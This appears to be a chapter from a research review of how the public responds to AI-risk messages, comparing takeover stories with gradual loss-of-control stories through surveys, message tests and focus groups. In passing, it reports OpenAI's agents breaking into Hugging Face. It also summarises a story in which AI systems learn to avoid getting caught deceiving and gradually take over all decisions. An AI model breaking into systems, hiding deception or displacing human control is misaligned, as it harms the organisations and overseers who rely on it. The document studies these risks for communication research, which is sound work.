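Concern is only a proxy for urgency, because worried people may still do nothing. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

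They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question shows four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picks the most and least compelling. Suppose someone sees messages about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, then picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two choices settle every pair that includes jobs or extinction, which is five of the six possible pairs. Only this person's preference between the children and inequality messages remains unknown.

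Each respondent answered 15 such questions, which had 60 places for messages in total, so a typical person saw each of the 18 messages three or four times. Across the whole sample, the choices gave nearly 80,000 comparisons between pairs of messages. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its votes for worst from its votes for best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 3,500 times, with 1,050 votes for best and 700 for worst, would score 0.1. A message with as many votes for best as for worst would score zero.

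MaxDiff has an advantage over ratings because it makes people choose among the options. People who rate each option separately can say they are very concerned about everything, as many of Clearer Thinking's participants more or less did.

Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. People more often picked the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score of all. Trippenbach and colleagues state in their summary that it came last "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

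Other surveys conflict on whether young people are more worried about AI in general. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, in which 57% of those aged 18 to 25 considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in the institute's June 2026 poll, in which 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Respondents rated risk in the first survey and weighed concern against excitement in the second, so a young person could easily count as worried in only the first.

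### What a last place means

The message test did not include gradual loss of control among its six themes. Jobs and inequality appear early in many gradual stories, but a message about losing your job doesn't address humanity losing its influence. The test therefore compares extinction with more familiar harms, and cannot show whether a gradual story would be more effective than a takeover story. It does give campaigners a reason to open with something like the layoffs at Hammer Co., if listeners who care about jobs will keep following the story after that.

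MaxDiff scores are also relative, so some theme had to come last. If 60% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 50% after reading about extinction, extinction would rank lower. It would also rank lower if the figures were 6% and 5%, though a campaigner would draw a very different lesson.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban. When it was a set of compulsory safety measures, only 21% chose essentially the same ban. A message about extinction might similarly do badly against one about children and quite well against one about copyright.

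With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also drag down the theme's average. The mental health theme included the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the theme's average from about zero to well below zero. Three better-written messages about existential risk might also have scored higher. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small share of the possible messages.

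They also asked people what would move them, but didn't check whether anyone then signed anything or called anyone. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the winning theme may lead some people to retrain instead of contacting a politician.

One of the explanations Trippenbach and colleagues give for why existential risk came last concerns ridicule. They argue that films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help people imagine a takeover, but make it seem to belong with "superhero villains" instead of serious policy. This is plausible, but the message test can't confirm it. Respondents could have picked a message as least compelling because they found it laughable, dull, unbelievable or too upsetting to think about, and the test doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

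Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four present the test as support for a strategy they have already argued for at length, so independent researchers should repeat it. However, they take existential risk seriously and say early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail.

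### Believing in extinction and ranking it low

Trippenbach and colleagues want to raise the salience of AI, which was very low when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

The clearest evidence on how much AI matters to voters comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters in the United States, conducted by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity to extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and still did not rank AI as important.

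These figures imply that only about two voters in 100 both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. That is around 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with between 5% and 6% of those who did not (four of 73). Rounding could account for most of the difference. Thinking AI will probably kill everyone seems to make a voter hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

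Low salience therefore isn't unique to gradual stories. Extinction is the most frightening ending a takeover story can have, and even people who think it likely mostly rank other issues higher. The headline's claim that they "don't care" is an overstatement, though. Voters could choose only two issues, and some may think AI is urgent but other issues matter more. Others may think extinction is likely but far off, perhaps 200 years away.

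Voters also seldom bring up AI without a prompt. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people in June to name the most important political issue in a few words of their own. The economy came first (34%). Climate change had its own category (1%) but AI did not, so any answers that mentioned AI must have been counted under "other" (6%) or a broader category.

Part of the reason may be that people see AI as more of a threat to others than to themselves. In Clearer Thinking's study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about its effects on society, and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. In Eom and colleagues' study, 49% saw a high risk to society and 24% saw one to themselves. These questions were about AI in general, so the answers are not evidence that gradual dangers feel especially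 distant.

Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. In the magazine's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a leading issue.

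Internet searches give some support to this view. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very rare despite public warnings from experts and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, when newspapers reported the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The death of one named boy seems to have drawn more attention than the risk of human extinction. But search data are volatile, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, and people may have been curious about the news without wanting to do anything.

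If salience depends on a crisis, gradual stories are at a disadvantage. A takeover might begin with an alarming incident, whereas Christiano warned in a 2019 post that people could handle every small failure well and never experience a medium-sized one. Better storytelling could only partly make up for this disadvantage, because it would come from the events themselves. All of these surveys came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so they can't show whether an incident of that size was enough to change anyone's priorities.

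### Agreement about an off switch

Voters are concerned about losing control of AI, even though the issue has low salience. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters recruited through online panels that anyone can join. Of these, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers.

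Another statement, about the risk of losing control, drew 84% agreement. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which give the exact wording, show that it combined two claims, that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure something is done about it. Voters who doubted the first claim but liked the second could not answer them separately. People also tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, and none of these three mentioned a drawback or an objection.

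Most of the institute's other policy questions did include an opposing argument or a rival option. Across eight such questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The questions covered different policies, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that agreement in the eighties is partly due to the question format. A large majority still supports control. In the same poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, so many voters may see it as a problem to deal with later.

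The three statements also fit takeover stories better than gradual ones, because they concern control over AI systems. In many gradual stories, people lose control over the economy and the state even while individual systems do what their owners ask. An off switch helps when people can manage without the misbehaving machine. In Critch's story, people depend on the automated companies for their basic needs, so switching the companies off would endanger the people it was supposed to protect. A voter could agree with all three statements without having thought about that problem.

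## Experiments on vividness and urgency

Polls can show that people rank AI low, but not whether a different story would change their minds. Psychologists have described several habits of mind that suggest it might. Most of these seem to favour the takeover story, because it is harder to show who gets hurt, and when, in a gradual one.

### Who gets hurt, and when

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people can picture a robot uprising because they have seen one in films, but few could describe a society that had slowly stopped responding to its citizens. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superhuman AI are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make those scenarios the greatest risk. The early parts of a gradual story have familiar examples,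 such as layoffs and scams, which should make those harms seem likely but not make the story's ending seem more likely.

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to feel more sympathy for one particular person than for a large number of people, and to be more willing to help that person. Later studies have had inconsistent results. A writer could easily add a victim to Hammer Co., such as Ruth, who is 58 and has made hammers since she left school. But Ruth would be losing her job, while the story is meant to warn that everyone, including her boss, loses influence. A takeover story is also about a threat to everyone, but its author can show that threat through one person's death.

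People also remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues think this puts takeover stories at a disadvantage, because no reader has encountered a swarm of nanomachines. They see the 1983 film *The Day After* as an exception, crediting it with changing opinion and policy on nuclear weapons although no full nuclear war had happened. They think the film had this effect because millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, and children learned about Hiroshima at school.

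By that reasoning, a gradual story should start with an advantage, since almost everyone has argued with an automated phone line. But people remember those calls as annoying, which may encourage them to treat the whole story as a complaint about bad customer service.

Psychological distance, which tends to keep a danger abstract, is a harder problem. A takeover story can reduce it by giving a date, as *AI 2027* does. A gradual story has at least two important dates, which may be decades apart. Life may still be very pleasant in the year when it becomes too late to turn back, and giving the later year, when the drinking water runs out, makes the danger sound remote.

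People also misjudge compounding growth, a mistake known as exponential growth bias. Suppose AI systems make 1% of a company's important decisions this year, and the share doubles every year. After three years it is 8%, and the managers may still feel in charge. After six years it is 64%. Someone who saw the share rise by one percentage point in the first year and expected the same rise every year would have predicted 7%. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes the pace of *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. The same bias could make a gradual story feel comfortably slow, but this matters only if the change compounds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be much slower.

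Trippenbach and colleagues expect a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to catch people's attention and then make them dismiss the message. They cite terror management theory, which holds that people become defensive when reminded that they will die. A gradual story in which people end up comfortable but powerless would avoid this reaction.

But fear can also help a message spread. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills had people pass information along a chain, and they report that dread plays a part in how people amplify risks as they retell them. They describe dread risks as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic. A takeover is all of these, whereas in a gradual story people choose most of the early steps, and there may be no deaths for years. So the psychology doesn't clearly favour either kind of story, because the deaths in a takeover story could make people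 repeat it or stop listening.

### Vivid messages often fail

Most of these predictions assume that vivid messages persuade better than dull ones. The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes this verdict and describes later studies. Some researchers found that vivid details distracted people from the argument. Others found that people judged a vivid message more persuasive even though it did not change their attitudes any more than a dull one did.

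That last result suggests that campaigners may be mistaken to choose a story because it feels powerful. It also weakens the evidence from message tests such as the one by Trippenbach and colleagues, because people may be wrong about what persuades them.

Blondé and Girandola then combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found a more encouraging average. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones, and intentions by 0.39. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average reader of a vivid message is more persuaded than about 62% of people who read the dull version. Without the most extreme results, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. Even these may be too high, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the numbers behind it.

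The average may also be a poor guide to warnings about AI. Most of the experiments used students, and most of the messages were about products or health. Vividness had a smaller effect on attitudes when the topic was negative, such as a disease, than when it was positive, by about 0.41 standard deviations. That difference is larger than the average effect. For intentions, the difference was not significant.

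One explanation for the mixed results suggests that vividness and ridicule are connected. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) proposed the availability-valence hypothesis, which says that vivid details bring more associations to mind and make a message more or less persuasive depending on whether those associations are favourable to it. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* reports a series of experiments that support this hypothesis.

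If the hypothesis is right, a vivid story about a killer robot could make one reader more worried and another less worried, because it reminds the second of a silly film. A researcher who looked only at the average might then find no effect. A vivid gradual story would bring different things to mind, perhaps a cousin who lost her job, which isn't funny but isn't about humanity losing control either.

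### One victim or many

Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested whether the identifiable victim effect applies to AI risks. They wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and the other with statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, gave each person one story, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after reading it.

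All the stories increased concern, and those about a single victim increased it significantly more than those that gave statistics (p = 0.016). But the difference was small. If about 900 people read each type of story, that p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 standard deviations, so the average reader of a one-victim story would be more concerned than about 54% of those who read the statistics.

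Readers also found the one-victim stories more vivid, and this appeared to explain the whole difference in concern. One figure caption in the online account describes the one-victim stories as less vivid, but this is probably a mistake. In the published analysis, statistical stories produced less concern through their effect on vividness, so readers must have found them less vivid, unless vivid stories somehow reassured people. A more serious problem for the vividness explanation is that the researchers could not assign vividness at random, so some readers may have called a story vivid because it had already worried them.

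The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Unlike the others, which came from news reports, it described a hypothetical future. This suggests people can respond to a danger that hasn't happened yet, which is encouraging for writers of both sudden and gradual failure stories. But a nerve agent kills quickly, and most people already have some idea of what poison gas does. A gradual story would need to get a similar response to a slower, less familiar harm, such as a person's vote no longer making any difference.

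Ward and colleagues also recommend vivid writing about existential risk, but their evidence doesn't extend to that topic. They criticise a well-known example in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, because readers may not see why the request is dangerous. They prefer a passage about AI systems that earn money and rent more hardware until there are billions of them. This passage is easier to imagine, but like the strawberry example it has no victim, and they did not report testing it.

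### Headlines about extinction

The harms in most of Ward's stories already exist. Critics of existential-risk campaigns often complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from such harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024. There were 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

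Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines each, with short opening texts. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so they would differ in content but not tone.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points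 higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

Participants, even those who had just read about extinction, thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They also rated the impact of both about equally, although human extinction would be much worse than a biased hiring program. They may have given high ratings to everything, or they may not have pictured extinction when they answered.

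These experiments weaken one objection to takeover stories, but they do not show how gradual stories compare. The existential headlines could describe either a takeover or a gradual failure, and the immediate harms were ordinary technology harms that did not accumulate into a permanent loss of control.

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including support for a petition, but not ridicule. A participant could have found the headlines silly and still rated AI slightly more dangerous, and the researchers would have seen only the rating. Hoes herself referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results online. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the finding but called that phrase "beyond obnoxious".

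### Bringing the date closer

If distance makes a danger feel less urgent, an earlier date should make people more worried. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) summarises a test of this idea that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group received no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, and answered questions about their worries and the policies they supported.

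The forecast's date made very little difference. The university's summary is hard to interpret because it reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs. Support for retraining programmes or a universal basic income hardly changed.

If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. A comparison between two groups of that size could easily miss a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is about the size of Ward's effect. So the study is good evidence against a large effect of dates but not against a small one.

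Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a date only two years away. If so, campaigners who give an early date make the danger feel closer but their forecast less credible. A gradual story could have an advantage because it can begin with changes that listeners have already seen, and they don't have to believe that everything will be different by a certain year. But this is only a possibility, since Menon and Zhang tested short forecasts about jobs, with no characters or loss of human control.

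### Does a story need a villain?

Many gradual stories lack a machine with a plan, which may weaken them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether people see AI differently when writers describe it in human terms. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either language models, such as chatbots, or the systems that recommend films and products. Some participants read that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understood the mechanisms behind them.

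The researchers used Bayes factors to compare people's answers before and after reading. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the data are ten times as probable if the effect exists as if it doesn't. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control to AI, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the two versions.

A writer may therefore lose little by saying that companies use software to cut costs rather than that the software wants to cut them. But human-sounding verbs alone don't make an AI a villain. These texts were neutral explanations, and neither version gave the AI a motive for hurting anyone.

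Another 97 people read extracts from articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The result on fear of losing control was inconclusive, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which could have hidden a real change.

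People who had read the warnings also used more human terms when they described a chatbot conversation in their own words. This might mean that readers partly create the villain themselves. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this difference in wording strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only about 2.7 and call a similar figure weak elsewhere in the paper.

### Why the results differ

The results are less contradictory than they look, because the researchers made different kinds of comparison.

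| Experiment | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about existential risk with no headlines | AI seemed more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five |
| Hou and colleagues, warning articles | The same people before and after reading | Clear changes in two outcomes |
| Ward and colleagues | One victim with statistics | A gap of about 0.1 standard deviations |
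| Menon and Zhang | Dates of 2026, 2030 and 2060 | Little difference |
| Hou and colleagues, neutral articles | Human terms with mechanical terms | Probably no meaningful difference |

Reading a warning usually changes people's answers somewhat compared with reading nothing. Presenting the same danger differently has much less effect, and Clearer Thinking's longer descriptions fit this pattern. If gradual stories are weaker than takeover stories, the difference may well be small, because the two are ways of presenting the same danger. It could be larger if listeners think the two stories are about different dangers, since Hou and colleagues suspect that the substance of a text matters more than its style.

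Personal involvement may matter more than vividness or urgency. When people wrote about a risk in their own lives with an AI system's help, Ashkinaze and colleagues found much larger effects than Ward did. Campaigners might therefore do better to ask listeners where they have already lost a say in something than to describe a more frightening machine.

Studies without a comparison group can make a story look more powerful than it is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, was also the speaker. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew only a little about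 the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

This is some evidence against the prediction that people will dismiss a message about everyone dying. But anyone put off by the title could have skipped the event, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The event also included arguments and questions, so the result can't be attributed to the takeover story alone.

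Persuading people is also easier than getting them to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy. A pessimistic statement increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and one that described both benefits and harms increased it by 4 points.

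Statements that weren't pessimistic made people less willing to sign a petition, by about 3 points. Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did, so researchers who measure urgency by asking about intentions could greatly overestimate it.

The result for balanced statements may also apply to gradual stories, many of which describe real benefits, such as cheap goods and better health, alongside harms. Listeners might conclude that the government should act but feel less need to act themselves. This is a guess, because Battiston and colleagues tested economic statements, not stories about losing control, but researchers could easily check it.

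### A direct comparison

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to read either a takeover story or a gradual one, and none measured ridicule. A small pilot study by Noah Wilson, an AI safety campaigner, comes closest. He gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four texts. One summarised expert warnings, and another explained how AI systems can take their goals too literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company.

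The fourth text was a story about gradually losing control. In it, companies train their AI systems not to steal or deceive, but some may only learn not to get caught. Competition keeps development fast. Eventually AI systems make all the decisions, and companies and countries cannot return to human control without putting themselves at a disadvantage.

The gradual story received the highest average scores for increasing concern (1.88) and support for regulation (2.04). The lowest scores, for the text about literal goals, were 1.24 and 1.60. But with only 25 people reading each text, these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). Even if the differences in concern were real, Wilson would have needed just over 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting them. He also asked people how much the text had changed their views, which they may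 not judge well, and his friends may have wanted to please him. The pilot is weak evidence that a gradual story can be as persuasive as other explanations, but it did not include a takeover story.

A better experiment would use pairs of stories that differ mainly in how humans lose control. For example, both stories in a pair could be about Ines, who runs the control room of a city's water company. In the takeover version, an AI system locks her out one night and seizes the pumps, and copies of it do the same in every other city. In the gradual version, the company gives its software one more decision every few months for nine years. By the time Ines wants to overrule it, nobody remembers how to run the pumps by hand, and every other city has the same problem. In both versions, people end up alive but permanently dependent on machines that decide how much water they get.

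Twenty pairs of stories by different authors would be more convincing than one pair. Half could follow a character like Ines and half describe only the city, to test whether an identifiable victim helps one kind of story more than the other. Each participant would read a single story.

To measure ridicule, the researchers could ask participants to write the comment they would post under the story. Raters who didn't know which version each participant had read would then count the jokes and the comparisons with films. Participants would also retell the story for a friend, rate how close and concrete it felt, and get the chance to sign a real petition. A week later, the researchers could ask them what they remembered.

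Comparing the jokes with the retellings would show whether gradual stories escape ridicule even from readers who understand that control is lost permanently, or only from those who think the story is about a badly run water company.

Some of these measurements need far more people than others. If 10% of comments on takeover stories and 5% of comments on gradual stories were mocking, an experiment would need about 430 readers for each kind of story to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a gap in concern of 0.1 standard deviations, it would need about 1,600 for each. If 4% of people signed the petition after a takeover story and 3% after a gradual one, it would need about 5,300 for each. The real numbers would be somewhat higher because some stories would be better than others. But Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people across three experiments,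 and Battiston and colleagues recruited 11,418 for one, so an experiment on this scale is feasible.

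## What listeners say in their own words

Researchers can let people talk in their own words, which makes it easier to tell what they mean when they say they fear losing control to AI.

### What people bring up themselves

People often mention fears about takeover and work together. Engagious' *Swing Voter Project* is a series of monthly focus groups with Americans who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and Donald Trump in 2024. In August 2025, 11 such voters in Georgia discussed AI. Sago, a research firm that helps run the project, quotes one as saying, "I'm worried it'll take over the world. Kill jobs. The list is endless." Others worried that trading bots would crash the financial markets or that AI would overtake human thinking. A gradual story could use all of these worries, but the voters listed them separately, and none of the published remarks explains how one might lead to another.

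A few people do see why unemployment could harm more than those who lose their jobs. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered questions by speaking into a microphone. They most often worried about a lack of regulation, lost jobs and the erosion of truth. When asked about mass layoffs, a 79-year-old woman from Michigan said, "I don't think that robots buy consumer goods", and concluded that the economy would collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stranger outcome, in which machines keep the economy running but it no longer serves people like her.

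Pew Research Center (2025) asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. According to a summary by New Space Economy (2025), 27% of them mentioned the weakening of human skills and relationships, 17% a loss of human control and only 9% lost jobs. A teacher in her forties told Pew that curiosity and creativity were among the human traits that "AI is slowly taking over from us". She was talking about children's schoolwork, but her sentence could have come from a gradual AI failure story.

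Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that the company's chatbot, Claude, held with 80,508 of its users in December 2025. About 22% worried about jobs and the economy, and almost as many worried about human autonomy. One user no longer felt in charge, and said "it feels like Claude is drawing the line". But the autonomy category combined several complaints, including AI that decides without oversight, people becoming passive and people having AI forced on them. Claude also sorted the answers into categories, and its users don't represent the general public.

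### Whose control?

People clearly do bring up control without a campaigner's help, but they may not mean what the campaigner means.

In spring 2026, a volunteer with about 160 hours of political canvassing experience canvassed in New York for Alex Bores, a Democratic primary candidate friendly to AI safety. Canvassers normally start from whatever the voter cares about and connect it to the candidate. This volunteer talked about AI instead, over around five shifts, and about 90% of the voters stayed for the whole conversation. They accepted phrases such as "could lose control over". The volunteer concluded that, within about six months, voters had become surprisingly open to talking about existential risk.

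A reader of the account replied that it showed no such thing. The reader argued that people who dislike AI mostly dislike what companies, employers and governments do with it. They have no say over this, so "loss of control" makes them think of powerful institutions using AI on them. The reader added that the idea of an AI system taking over the world is so odd that most people would think of it only when discussing a film.

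The volunteer partly conceded the point, and had never asked anyone to fear extinction more than unemployment. The volunteer was surprised that voters were alarmed at all, and a year earlier would have expected them to call AI a word predictor or a financial bubble. Another reader had found that ordinary people ask whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will become Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but take the question about jobs more seriously.

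The volunteer was trying to win votes and also judged which conversations had been persuasive. Their impressions are still a useful record of which phrases voters will tolerate, but they can't show what the voters pictured.

Other evidence suggests that people understand "control" in different ways. For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, an interviewer questioned 101 people in New York and New Jersey, about half at their front doors and the rest mostly in parks. One question initially concerned politicians who supported "controls on developing more powerful AI", and at least one person thought this meant giving politicians control of the AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* discusses people's control over their own careers.

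A plain definition can help raise concern. The New York interviewer told people that some companies were trying to build AI far smarter than any human at nearly everything. Almost everyone then worried that it would become too powerful for humans to control. Of the 96 people with an opinion on whether to develop it, only two wanted it developed under current regulations or as fast as possible. However, the interviewer often waited for people's first reaction and then read out only the two or three answer options closest to it, so the interviewer's own views could easily have affected the results.

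The reader who criticised the canvasser treats fear of companies and governments as a separate subject from loss of control. That is right for a story about a sudden takeover, but in a gradual one, companies and governments use AI on people who have no say, sometimes for years. A voter who expects this has understood an early part of the story, though she may not realise that the executives and ministers eventually lose control too.

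### Testing a script with a dial

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Participants listened to a script and turned a dial up or down to show their reactions from moment to moment. They were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

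The July script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Liberals may have needed less convincing. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), 63% of liberal Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 45% in 2023. Over the same period, the share among conservative Republicans fell by 14 percentage points.

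In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

This is encouraging for campaigners who can point to a real event, but it doesn't measure how much the event helped. Engagious does not report how many people took part or how they scored each passage, and focus groups are usually small. It did not randomly assign participants to the July or August script. The scripts also differed in other ways, and the August participants had seen two or three more weeks of news. Participants also heard an optimistic script about AI, with promises of miracles in health and food production and an "infinitely patient tutor"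 for children. Engagious itself calls many of that script's arguments weak, and a better opposing script might have undone some of the persuasion.

The August groups also brought up films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. These groups found the danger more plausible, which is not what we would expect if takeover stories suffer because they sound like films. The new script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, so participants had a cue, but people also make such comparisons without one. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also described *The Terminator* and said, "People relate to that". A woman in Florida told Slingshot Strategies that she opposed AI in war because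 it "never ends well" in Hollywood films.

Researchers who count every comparison with a film as ridicule will overestimate how common ridicule is. They have to check whether the speaker is using the film to dismiss the danger or to explain it.

Two other phrases in the scripts are more relevant to gradual stories. In July, participants were unmoved by the claim that AI is "making people dumber", because those who used it didn't think it was doing that to them. They did worry about children. In August, "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better, especially with liberals.

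"Dumber" failed even though Pew found that weakened skills and relationships were the most common reason for rating AI's risks as high, probably because people notice this damage in others rather than in themselves. That could be a problem for gradual stories, in which people lose skills until nobody can check the machines. A listener may accept that the staff of a large hospital could forget how to work without software, but take offence at the suggestion that she is forgetting how to think.

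"Dehumanizing" avoids the insult but is vague. It could refer to an automated phone line, a teenager's chatbot girlfriend or the permanent loss of human influence. Listeners may have responded more warmly to it because each could apply it to a different complaint.

### Why people rejected a one-sentence warning

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans that year to explain their view of the statement. It sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could count under several.

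| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

Only about ten people in 342 gave science fiction as a reason, so ridicule seems to have been a minor obstacle among ordinary people who rejected the warning, or at least one they seldom mentioned. They may have been more polite in a survey than they would be among friends. Rethink Priorities also cautions that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions.

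The statement named two rival problems, which made it easy for people to say that other problems matter more. Many objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war, and might still have supported action on AI. Younger people were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43% versus 28%), often climate change.

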